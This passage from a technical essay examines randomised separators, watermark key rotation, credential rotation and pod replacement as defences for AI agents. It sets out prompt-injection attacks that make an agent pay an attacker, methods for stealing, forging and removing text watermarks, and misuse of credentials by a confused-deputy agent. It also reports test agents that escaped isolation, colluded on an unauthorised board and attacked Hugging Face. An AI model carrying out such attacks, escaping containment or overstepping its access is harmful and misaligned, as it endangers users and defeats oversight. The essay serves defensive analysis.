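In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a bill. The standard attack puts an obvious instruction in the bill, and PIGuard removes it. The improved attack presents the attacker's account as the correct one to pay, in wording typical of a bill. PIGuard removes nothing, and the agent pays the attacker. Separators around the bill would mark its contents as information, but the agent needs the account number from the bill to do what the user asked, so it could follow its instructions and still pay the attacker.

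Salting can fail for a similar reason. Some services save earlier answers and reuse one when a new prompt has nearly the same meaning, which lets an attacker plant a harmful answer for others to receive. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) tested adding a secret string to every prompt before the service compares them. This reduced the attack's success only slightly, probably because adding the same string to two prompts leaves them about as similar as before.

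AutoDojo's method could also find general attacks that still work after rotation. It tests each attack on several user requests and ranks it by how many it hijacks. If each request had different separators, the same ranking would favour attacks that work with most of them. The search can also be short. Against PIGuard, two rounds produced a success rate of 26.0%, and twelve rounds raised it only to 30.8%.

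Randomisation is most useful when an attack depends on a detail that the operator can change without changing the agent's job, such as a separator that the attacker has to imitate. It doesn't help when an attack depends on the agent treating a bill as genuine, because the retailer can't randomise that away without making the agent useless for paying bills. Checking the account number against a list of known suppliers is a better protection in that case.

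### What random changes cost

Random separators add very little delay, which Wang and colleagues measured at 0.06 milliseconds per request. Dorzhiev and Liu also found no loss of quality on 100 ordinary requests, although a language model did the grading. Changing the decoding settings can do more harm. Chen and colleagues warn that it may make answers less consistent for users. FlexLLM also varies the maximum length of an answer and sometimes allows only 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, which would cut many useful answers short.

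Salting takes more preparation than drawing new separators, which a program can do for every message. The operator needs access to the model's weights, has to train and test a separate copy for each deployment, and must repeat the work when the underlying model changes. Salting therefore suits occasional changes. A company that reaches a model only through a provider's API can't salt it itself.

Random changes also make faults harder to reproduce. If the agent gives one customer a wrong refund, a developer who repeats the conversation may get a different prompt and a correct answer. The operator can solve this by recording the configuration used for each request. Fresh separators are fairly safe to record because they are out of date by the time anyone reads the log. System prompts are more sensitive to record if the program will use them again.

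Testing also takes more work. With 84 separators and five versions of the system prompt, the retailer would have 420 combinations. Trying 100 attacks on each would take 42,000 requests, and the retailer would have to start again if it changed the model. Testing a random sample of combinations takes less work but can miss one that fails badly. Small samples also give imprecise results. If an attack succeeds in 15 of 30 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 33% and 67%.

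Random prompts can interfere with the protection of encrypted reasoning, because PPA writes the separators into the system prompt. If the retailer drew new separators for every message, Anthropic's API would treat the prompt as changed and reject or remove Claude's earlier reasoning. Keeping the same separators for a whole conversation would avoid this, but an attacker who learned a separator early could use it until the conversation ended.

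## Rotating watermark keys

A text watermark depends on a secret key, and a prober can infer what the key does from a model's ordinary answers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark the text their models write, according to *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic did so to comply with European Union transparency rules, Axios reports in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

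### How a key marks text

A model often has several equally good ways to continue a sentence. The retailer's agent might tell a customer that a parcel will "arrive" or "come" on Tuesday. In the kind of watermark that researchers have studied most, a program uses the secret key and the preceding token to divide all possible tokens into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, adding 2 makes the split 88% to 12% in favor of the green word. If only one continuation makes sense, such as the customer's order number, the model still chooses it. The lists change with the preceding token, so "arrive" might be green after "will" and red after "should".

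Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If the green list holds a share γ of all tokens, and *g* of a text's *T* tokens are green, the detector calculates

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 25%, a 200-token text written by a person should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about six. A text of that length with 90 green tokens has a *z*-score of 6.5, which would almost never happen by chance.

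Anthropic uses another kind, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a random number normally determines which of several suitable words the model picks. With the watermark, the key and a few preceding words determine the choice instead, and a detector checks whether the choices fit the key. Averaged over all possible keys, each word is as likely as it would be without the watermark.

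### Estimating the rule

A prober can estimate which words are green by comparing watermarked answers with ordinary text. If "arrive" follows "will" twice as often in the watermarked answers as in ordinary text, it is probably green after "will". Each answer adds to the evidence from earlier ones, as in the searches that build on partial answers.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated this comparison. They collected 30,000 answers from a watermarked model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. They then had a second model favour the words they believed to be green. On average, more than 80% of the resulting texts were well written and passed as watermarked, although the detector wrongly flagged at most one ordinary text in 1,000. Using about 10,000 answers gave nearly the same results.

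Someone could use such forgeries to make it look like a company's model wrote a harmful text. The method worked for harmful texts even though the collected answers were harmless.

The same estimate also helps remove a watermark, because a paraphrasing program can use it to avoid words that are probably green. On long texts with the watermark that experts then considered most promising, a paraphrasing program removed the mark at most 3% of the time without the estimate and more than 80% of the time with it. Jovanović and colleagues knew of no company using a text watermark at the time, so nobody could yet exploit their results in practice. Later papers, including *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), have refined the method.

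### What replacing the key achieves

The provider can spread its texts over *K* keys, so that a prober who collects *Q* texts has only about *Q*/*K* for each key. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) measured how the number of texts collected affects forgery when there is one key. Forgeries of harmful text succeeded at most 9% of the time with 100 texts, and up to 79% with 10,000. With 100 keys, a prober who collects 10,000 texts has about 100 for each. If the prober can't tell which key marked which text, the other 9,900 also hinder the forgery.

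Replacing the key on a schedule works less well, because a prober can use the dates of answers to tell which ones share a key. The prober can collect all the answers given between two key changes. At the peak rate of the alleged Alibaba campaign, collecting 10,000 answers takes about five minutes. To limit such a prober to 100 answers per key, the provider would have to change the key every three seconds.

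Old watermark keys stay useful to a forger. An operator that replaces a stolen API key can reject the old one from then on, but a watermark detector has to keep checking for old keys because people will go on asking about texts written months or years earlier. Someone who has learned last year's key can therefore still forge a text and claim it dates from last year.

The provider could stop accepting a key once it learns of the theft, but it would then no longer recognise the genuine texts marked with that key. Having many keys helps most here. If the provider has used 100 keys equally and gives one up, it can no longer recognise 1% of its old texts, whereas a provider with a single key could no longer recognise any of them.

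### The cost of testing many keys

The detector has to test a text against every key that might have marked it, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. If each key has a false positive rate *p*, the total rate for *K* keys is at most *Kp*. With 100 keys and *p* at one in a million, up to one human text in 10,000 would look watermarked. To keep the total rate at one in a million, the provider has to lower *p* to one in a hundred million.

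A stricter test needs a higher *z*, and therefore a longer text. Suppose 40% of the tokens in watermarked text are green, compared with 25% by chance. Setting the average *z* equal to the threshold gives the length

*T* = *z*² × 0.25 × 0.75 / (0.40 − 0.25)².

The table uses this formula and the normal approximation, with a total false positive rate of one in a million.

| Keys to test | False positive rate per key | Threshold for *z* | Tokens needed |
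|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 4.8 | 190 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 5.6 | 260 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 6.4 | 340 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 7.0 | 410 |

The text length needed for detection grows slowly as keys are added. A provider that changed its key every day would take 27 years to use 10,000 keys, and would then need texts less than twice as long as with one key. Short texts are affected most. A 200-token answer that a single-key detector would usually recognise will often fall below the threshold for 100 keys.

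Carmona and colleagues found a similar loss in KeyedLex, a watermark they designed, whose detector tests each sentence against several secret word lists. It detected 92% of KeyedLex-watermarked texts with four or eight lists, but only 85% with 16.

Computing time could become a problem sooner. Aremu and colleagues say that testing a key on text takes microseconds. Carmona and colleagues measured 9 to 69 milliseconds on 200-token texts for most of the watermarks they tested. Testing a million keys takes nine seconds at nine microseconds per key, but two and a half hours at nine milliseconds. Some of the measured time may be preparation that a detector does only once per text, so the true time per key when testing many keys probably lies in between.

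A provider that gave each customer a separate key might have a million keys. Separate keys would stop a prober from combining answers collected through different accounts, but they would also let the provider trace a text to the account that requested it. Anthropic says nobody can use its watermark to identify a user or organisation.

### Choosing a key at random

A provider can choose a key at random for each answer so that probers have no schedule to exploit. The first tests of this method produced conflicting results. Jovanović and colleagues still forged 68% to 73% of texts when the model switched among four keys. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, tried the same attack on a related watermark, and its success rate fell from 91% with one key to 13% with three and almost zero with more than seven.

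The amount of text available to the attacker probably explains much of the difference. Pang and colleagues gave the attacker 2.2 million tokens, or about 730,000 per key with three keys. Jovanović and colleagues collected up to 24 million, or up to six million per key with four keys. Using a few keys may therefore stop a prober who collects little text but only delay one who collects a lot.

Aremu and colleagues added a rule that the detector accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one key matches. The provider marks each genuine answer with one key, but a forger who learns from answers without sorting them by key tends to imitate several keys at once.

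If a forged text matches each of *K* keys independently with probability *q*, the chance that exactly one matches is

*Kq*(1 − *q*)^(*K*−1).

This chance is highest when *q* = 1/*K*, where it equals (1 − 1/*K*)^(*K*−1), or 42% for four keys. As long as the assumptions hold, collecting more answers can't raise the forger's chance above this limit. Adding keys barely lowers the limit, which never falls below about 37%. In the experiments, forgeries succeeded less often than the limit allows. The table gives the success rate for harmful texts imitating a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

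| Keys | Detector accepts any matching key | Detector requires exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 21% |
| 8 | 35% | 12% |

Spreading the answers across four keys lowered the success rate of forgery by 24 percentage points, and the new rule lowered it by another 30. Across four watermarks in the green-list family, four keys and the rule together cut the success rate from 64–87% to 15–26%. For a forger who trained a model on the answers, it fell further, from 74–82% to 1–6%. The detector rejected up to 3% of genuine texts.

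The rule can also reveal an attack, since a text that matches two keys is unlikely to be a single genuine answer. But a customer who pastes two answers into one document can produce the same result, so Aremu and colleagues recommend a review instead of an automatic accusation.

The defence weakens if an attacker can sort answers by key. When the researchers gave an attacker some answers labelled with their keys, a classifier trained on them sorted new answers with 92% accuracy, and forgery succeeded up to 65% of the time. Without labels, attackers reached a 62% success rate against a watermark whose green list never changes, and 45% against one whose list depends on the preceding tokens. A provider that changes keys on a schedule in effect supplies the labels, because an attacker can sort the answers by date.

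### Why several keys can make removal easier

Choosing keys at random also helps a prober who wants text without a watermark. Suppose a model has no preference between "arrive" and "come". One key may raise the probability of "arrive" to 88% and another may do the same for "come", but over many keys the two words appear about equally often. Someone who sends the same request repeatedly can estimate how often the unmarked model would choose each word, and generate text from those estimates. Pang and colleagues found that this removed the watermark 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% with more than seven.

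The provider therefore has to choose which attack to make harder. With one key at a time, a prober who repeats a request sees the same token preference every time and has to wait for the key to change. Choosing keys at random removes that wait but makes it harder for a forger to sort the answers by key. The removal attack needs repeated requests for every token, so Pang and colleagues recommend limiting how quickly each user can send them. A prober with thousands of accounts could get around this limit.

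Aremu and colleagues report that their method doesn't make watermarks easier to remove, but they tested only paraphrasing, not the attack that repeats a request to average out the keys. The standard paraphrasing program removed at most 14% of the marks and a stronger version removed 88% to 94%, with little difference between one key and four.

A similar trade-off exists with a single key, because most watermarks already change their preferences within a text. Carmona and colleagues measured how often forgeries passed and how much of the detector's ability to recognise marked text was lost after the most damaging edit. The detectors wrongly accepted 5% of ordinary texts as marked, so a forgery rate of 5% or 6% is close to chance. These results are for a small model, OPT-1.3B.

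| Watermark | What changes its preferences | Forgeries accepted | Detection ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing | 100% | 15% |
| KGW-1 | The previous token | 94% | 37% |
| KGW-4 | Several previous tokens | 5% | 93% |
| SynthID | Several previous tokens | 6% | 66% |
| KeyedLex | The grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 53% |

If the watermark's token preferences depend on several preceding tokens, the same combination rarely recurs, so a prober learns little about it. But changing one of those tokens also changes which tokens the detector counts as preferred next, so rewording easily erases the watermark.

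### Watermarks in use

Anthropic hasn't said in its published explanations how many keys it uses or whether it replaces them. It does say that other providers' watermarks would have different keys, so learning Claude's would not help someone forge theirs.

If Claude's watermark behaves like the public version of SynthID, rotating its key would add little protection against the forgers in Carmona and colleagues' tests, who had at most 12,000 texts and hardly did better than chance. A company with millions of answers might do better, and *RLSpoofer* (2026) cites evidence that even watermarks designed to leave word probabilities unchanged produce text that differs measurably from human writing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on them. Paraphrasing is a more immediate weakness, and rotation doesn't help against it, because rewording a text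 disrupts the mark whichever key produced it.

Pang and colleagues showed that someone who can see a detector's confidence score can also build a forged text piece by piece, keeping the words that raise the score. This took about three detector queries per token and succeeded 98% of the time against one common watermark. A 200-token forgery would need about 600 queries, far fewer than the 10,000 answers needed to learn the rule beforehand. Rotating the key between forgeries wouldn't help, because the forger starts a new search each time.

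The researchers stopped this attack by adding noise to the score. The noise depends on the text and a secret, so a forger can't average it away by submitting the same text again. This cut forgery to 0% and lowered the detector's accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.2%. Anthropic currently offers its detector only to selected organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

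Some forgeries don't require knowing the key. Adding the word "not" to a genuine answer leaves nearly all of the watermark intact. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 make small edits that turned watermarked answers into false statements, and the detector still identified 94% of them as watermarked. A digital signature would expose such edits, because changing even one character makes it invalid. But anyone who wanted to hide where a text came from could also change one character, or delete the signature.

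## Replacing an agent's credentials and servers

Unlike an old watermark key, an agent's stolen database key becomes useless once the company revokes it. But the agent still needs access, so the company has to issue a new key and put it where the agent can use it.

### Where agents keep their credentials

The retailer's agent needs a key for the model it runs on, a login for the order database and a token for the refund service. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, describes the same mix of credentials in real agents. Developers often leave these credentials in plain text on the machine where the agent runs, commonly in the command history, in settings files that a program loads at startup, and in configuration files that specify how an agent reaches its tools.

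Some of those configuration files end up on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) were valid. Developers paste keys straight into these files partly because popular setup guides often include that step.

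Google API keys were the most common valid type, at 19%, followed by logins for PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, at 14%, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026). A stolen key for a search service mostly results in charges to its owner, while a stolen database login can expose everything the agent can look up.

Secrets also collect in files that developers rarely think about. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before running a command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the whole command, including any password in it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of the file that stores these approvals. Programs that scan for leaked keys often miss these secrets because they look for the typical format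 of a key, and a password inside a command can be an ordinary word. Apiiro found more secrets in chat transcripts and in the notes agents keep for later sessions.

Many developers put keys in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. This keeps the keys out of the code, but the agent may still be able to read them. Microsoft (2026) found that a version of Claude Code for GitHub hid these variables from the commands it ran but not from its own file-reading tool. Anthropic has since fixed this.

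Replacing secrets doesn't help if the agent reads the new ones in the same way. In TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an engineer's coding assistant needed one access token from a file that also held production passwords. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, it read the whole file and sent the contents to an outside AI service. When the file was missing from a new copy of the project, the assistant read all the environment variables instead. It then recommended rotating the exposed credentials. This was reasonable, but if the company had put the new passwords in the same file, the next session would have exposed them too.

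### When the agent uses its key for someone else

A prober doesn't have to steal an agent's login if the agent will use it on the prober's behalf. Suppose a customer's complaint contains planted instructions to look up another customer's address. If the retailer's agent follows them, it signs in to the database with its own login and reveals the address. The attack would work even if the retailer replaced the login every minute, because the agent would use whichever login was current.

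Computer scientists call a program that is tricked into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". Microsoft warns of this risk in OpenClaw, software for running agents on one's own machines, which can read text from strangers and act with whatever credentials its owner has assigned. *Invisible Ink* (2026) describes a demonstration in which hidden text in a proposed code change made a developer's agent leak data from other projects. Such misuse is hard to detect because, as GitGuardian points out, the credential is valid, the request is well formed and the agent is using a tool it is supposed to use.

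One partial remedy is to keep credentials away from the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, describes how one system changed the way it stores them. The first version kept them in a file that every command session loads, and later versions kept them in a settings file with restricted permissions. The planned version gives them to a proxy, a separate program that the agent's requests pass through. A proxy can add the credentials to each request after it leaves the agent, so nobody can talk the agent into printing them. But the proxy will also add them to any request that a prober has persuaded the agent to make.

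In this case, narrowing what a credential can access limits the damage more than rotating it does. If the retailer's agent has a login for all two million customers' orders, one successful injection could expose any of them. With a token from the order system that covers only the signed-in customer, the agent can't follow planted instructions to look up anyone else's address. It could still misuse its access to that customer's orders, for example by issuing a refund nobody asked for, so larger refunds might also need a person's approval.

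### From a search to stolen data in five minutes

Attackers who steal keys can now use them within minutes. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 5, 2026) describes attackers' agents that search GitHub for application secrets and use them to get into companies' systems. In one case, an agent found a client secret, which works like a password for a program, and signed in with it. Five minutes after the search started, the agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing keys and passwords.

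*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them* (2026), a GitGuardian article in Help Net Security, adds that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong API version. The agent succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later. A person might have needed much longer to read the error and look up the correct version.

The five-minute figure comes from a single case and is not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses. Accounts differ on which software the attacker used. GitGuardian links the case to ARTEX, an open-source program for automated security testing that appeared in July 2026, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed the attack only to agentic software in general. Other attacks took longer. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX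 AI framework* (2026) reports that one group went from choosing targets to privileged access in just under three hours.

Such agents can find many exposed secrets. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. More than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

Deleting a secret from the code doesn't remove it from GitHub, because the site keeps earlier versions. GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated repository and let the ARTEX agent examine it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, including a key deleted in the next version of the code. The underlying model refused to use the credentials, so the test measures only how well the agent searches.

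### How much a short lifetime helps

Suppose a key is valid for *L* minutes and someone who steals it at a random moment needs *r* minutes before the first use. As with the replayed blocks of reasoning, the key expires first with probability *r*/*L*, as long as *r* is less than *L*. The thief's average time with a working key, counting the keys that expire too early as zero, is

(*L* − *r*)²/(2*L*).

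If a thief steals a key that lasts an hour at a random time, it has 30 minutes left on average. If the thief needs five minutes before using it, the key expires first in only one case out of 12.

| Key lifetime | Chance it expires within 5 minutes of the theft | Average time the thief can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 1.3 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 33% | 3.3 minutes |
| 1 hour | 8% | 25 minutes |
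| 24 hours | 0.3% | 12 hours |
| 90 days | Under 0.01% | 45 days |

One in 12 is too high an estimate of the defender's chances, because the agent in Microsoft's case spent part of the five minutes searching for the secret and needed only the rest to use it. If a thief needs one minute to use a stolen key, an hourly key expires in time in only one case out of 60.

An hourly key ends the thief's access soon afterwards, which matters most to an attacker who wants to keep that access, as in FlipIt. It also makes other limits more effective. If the retailer's database limits each key to 100 lookups a minute, a thief with 25 minutes of access can copy about 2,500 records. With a 90-day key and 45 days of access, the same limit would allow almost 6.5 million.

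Short lifetimes are far more useful against the theft of keys left in old code, because an agent that searches years of public code will almost always find a key that lasts an hour long after it has expired. The secrets from 2022 that still worked in 2026 were dangerous only because nobody had revoked them or set them to expire before then.

### Revoking a key after an alarm

Revocation also takes time. A person or an automated system has to detect the theft and decide to act, and then every service that accepts the key has to be notified that it is no longer valid. If these steps take *D* minutes in total, revocation prevents the first use only when *D* is shorter than *r*, the time between the theft and that first use.

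Revocation can still shorten the theft. If *D* is no longer than *L*, a stolen key now works for an average of

*D* − *D*²/(2*L*)

minutes after the theft, because some keys expire before the operator revokes them. The table assumes that the operator notices 90% of thefts and revokes those keys after ten minutes.

| Key lifetime | Average time a stolen key works, without detection | With 90% detected |
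|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 4.5 days |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 81 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 11 minutes |

Nearly all of the 4.5-day average for a 90-day key comes from the one theft in ten that the operator misses, so revoking stolen keys faster would barely reduce it. A shorter key lifetime limits the damage from these missed thefts.

Many thefts take far longer than ten minutes to detect. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* mentions an attack that started with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in the 44 hours before detection. A key that expired after an hour would have stopped working long before then. Revoking a 90-day key after 44 hours would still be much better than leaving it valid for another month.

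The last step, notifying every service of the revocation, can also be slow. Some services check each key with the system that issued it, so a revocation takes effect almost immediately. Others accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer again. If these tokens last an hour, a thief may keep access for up to an hour after the operator revokes the login that produced them. The operator can shorten the tokens' lifetime, but programs then have to renew them more often and will stop working sooner if the issuer fails.

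GitGuardian concludes that companies should reduce what an agent can reach before it runs, because an alarm may come only after the agent has used a key. The company sells tools for doing this, but the delays also support its conclusion.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. In August, METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

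According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI didn't discover until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach on July 16. A company under attack therefore can't count on the agents' operator to switch them off in time, so it needs its own limits on what a stolen key can do and how long it works.

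Those limits matter more when agents can communicate. If one of several hundred agents finds a working key, it can pass the key to all the others, and a short lifetime gives them less time to use it. A key replaced every hour would change about 70 times over three days. But this would help little if an agent could still read the place where new keys arrive, because it could collect each one and share it again. Tying each key to one session or machine would prevent the sharing.

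WorkOS, which provides login services for other companies' software, had a similar breach. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), a security researcher was testing ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated environment and took customer data from an internal sales application. WorkOS admitted that it had been slow to detect the requests. It then rotated the credentials for connected services and blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools. Blocking access was at least as important as rotating credentials, since new credentials alone would have left the application open to the next agent that found it. Neither step could recover the data, so WorkOS had to rely on the researcher's assurance that it had been deleted.

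### Replacing the servers

An operator can replace a server after finding an intruder's program on it, but may not find the program for a long time. *ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing servers continuously, without waiting for an alarm.

The Adaptive Defense Agent (ADA) works with Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across a group of computers. Kubernetes runs each program in a disposable unit called a pod. If a pod stops, Kubernetes can start another from the same stored image, a file that contains the program and everything it needs. ADA uses this to continually replace the pods that run AI services. Replacing a pod removes any program an intruder has installed inside it, and an attacker who has mapped the old pods has to map the new ones.

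One of the researchers works for R6 Security, which sells a product based on the same approach. *AI Inference Is Static. Attackers Know It*, by ussphoenix, promotes that product with the phrase "We rotate the environment, not the model." The approach is limited because the model stays the same. If someone has found a wording that gets past its refusals, the model will respond to it in much the same way in a new pod.

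The benefit for the rest of the system depends on how quickly an intruder can return. The program that collected passwords for 15 hours in the attacks described at the beginning would have lasted at most an hour in a pod that was replaced hourly, provided it hadn't spread. But the new pod has the same flaws because it comes from the same image. *Don't Wait to be Breached!* (2019), an earlier proposal for regenerating cloud servers, acknowledges that attackers can automate attacks against the regenerated machines. Replacement keeps an intruder out only if it happens before each new break-in is complete. An intruder that needs five minutes to get back in would control an hourly replaced pod 92% of the time.

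The operator could also switch between several different images, so that an attack on one fails on the others. Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026), in *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense*, point out that such designs assume an outsider can't tell which configuration is active, for instance from its response time. Suppose an attack works on one image out of four. A prober who can't tell them apart fails three times out of four, and each failure may set off an alarm. If the vulnerable image always answers a little faster, the prober can wait for it and attack only then.

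The operator also usually has to carry an agent's notes and conversation history over to the new pod, and any instruction planted in them will carry over too. The new pod needs working credentials, but if it gets the same ones as the old pod, a thief who copied them can still use them. The operator should therefore issue new credentials with each new pod and revoke the old ones.

Replacing a pod that runs a large model takes time as well. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and loads in 70 seconds at two gigabytes a second. If the pod can't serve requests while the model loads, it loses about 2% of its capacity with hourly replacement and 12% with replacement every ten minutes. The operator can avoid the gap by starting the new pod first, but has to pay for the spare hardware. An agent that uses another company's model through an API has no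 model to load, so replacing its pod is much quicker.

### How rotation goes wrong

Sometimes nobody rotates a stolen credential. In May 2026, attackers used credentials stolen from Microsoft to publish malicious software packages. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports that the packages were quickly removed but Microsoft apparently never replaced the credentials. About a month later, apparently the same attackers used the same credentials to plant malware in 73 of Microsoft's code repositories. GitHub disabled the repositories, which broke other people's software that depended on them.

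A company may hesitate to revoke a key because it doesn't know which programs use it. Suppose 12 programs use the key, and the security team has a 95% chance of knowing about each one. The chance that it knows about all 12 is 54%. In the other 46% of cases, revoking the key will probably break a program the team missed. GitGuardian therefore advises finding out which applications depend on a credential before rotating it, though this is hard to do during an attack.

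Scheduled rotation can make it easier to replace keys in an emergency. When the old key hasn't been stolen, the operator can let both the old and new keys work for a few days, see which programs still use the old one, and update them. Each scheduled rotation is also practice for an emergency, when the operator has to revoke the old key at once.

Rotation can also leave an intruder with a working credential. The client secret in Microsoft's case is a long-lived credential that a program exchanges for short-lived tokens. Shortening the tokens' lifetime from an hour to five minutes would hardly hinder someone who has the secret, because they can request a new token whenever the old one expires. Intruders may also create their own credentials. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, which summarises a later Microsoft report, describes an attack in which intruders added credentials to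 an application and then gave it the role of global administrator. Replacing the original secret would not have disabled the credentials they added. After a rotation, the operator therefore has to look for keys, accounts and permissions that appeared while the old credential was exposed.

An attacker with several stolen keys can also switch between them. ARTEX can automatically switch to another provider or key when the one supplying its AI models reaches its usage limit. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon found a campaign that used stolen AI keys to run agents that searched for more keys. Revoking keys one at a time would slow such a campaign only if the keys' owners revoked them faster than the agents found new ones.

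Automatic rotation has the opposite weakness, because an outsider can trigger it on purpose. GitGuardian recommends that, on critical systems, an attempt to use a decoy credential should immediately end the session or revoke credentials. Suppose the retailer responds to any such attempt by replacing all the agent's keys, which takes the agent offline for two minutes. A prober who can persuade the agent to try the decoy could keep it offline for a full day with 720 messages.

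False alarms could do the same without any attacker. The detector in the first worked example raised about 1,100 alarms per million sessions. If the operator handled a million sessions a day and rotated a shared key after every alarm, it would need a new key every 79 seconds.

Locking accounts after failed logins can cause similar trouble. In one attack with ARTEX on Microsoft 365 accounts, failed sign-ins peaked at 2,900 a minute. If a company locked each account after five failures, an attacker at that speed could lock up to 580 accounts a minute without guessing any password correctly. As with adjustable security settings, limiting the response to the session that caused the alarm is safer.

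### Official and industry guidance

Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends managed identities for programs on its cloud. The cloud platform gives the program an identity and handles its credentials, so the developer has no secret to paste into a file or publish by accident. For programs that can't use managed identities yet, Microsoft recommends renewing secrets, limiting how long they last and granting only the permissions each program needs. GitHub instructs users to rotate an exposed secret immediately and delete it from the code's history later.

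Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* makes a similar recommendation for the tools agents use. The company considers it safest for the program to request a token when needed and keep it in a vault, a protected store for secrets, but says this is safe only if implemented correctly.

OWASP, a security non-profit, includes credential misuse in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for agents. According to GitGuardian's summary of the list, OWASP connects leaked credentials with agents acting beyond their intended scope, and also warns about the misuse of legitimate tools. Expiry dates and managed identities help mainly with leaks. A managed identity leaves no credential in public code for an agent like ARTEX to find. However, an agent that has a managed identity can still use it on a stranger's behalf, and an intruder's program on the same server may be able to request tokens the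 same way the agent does.
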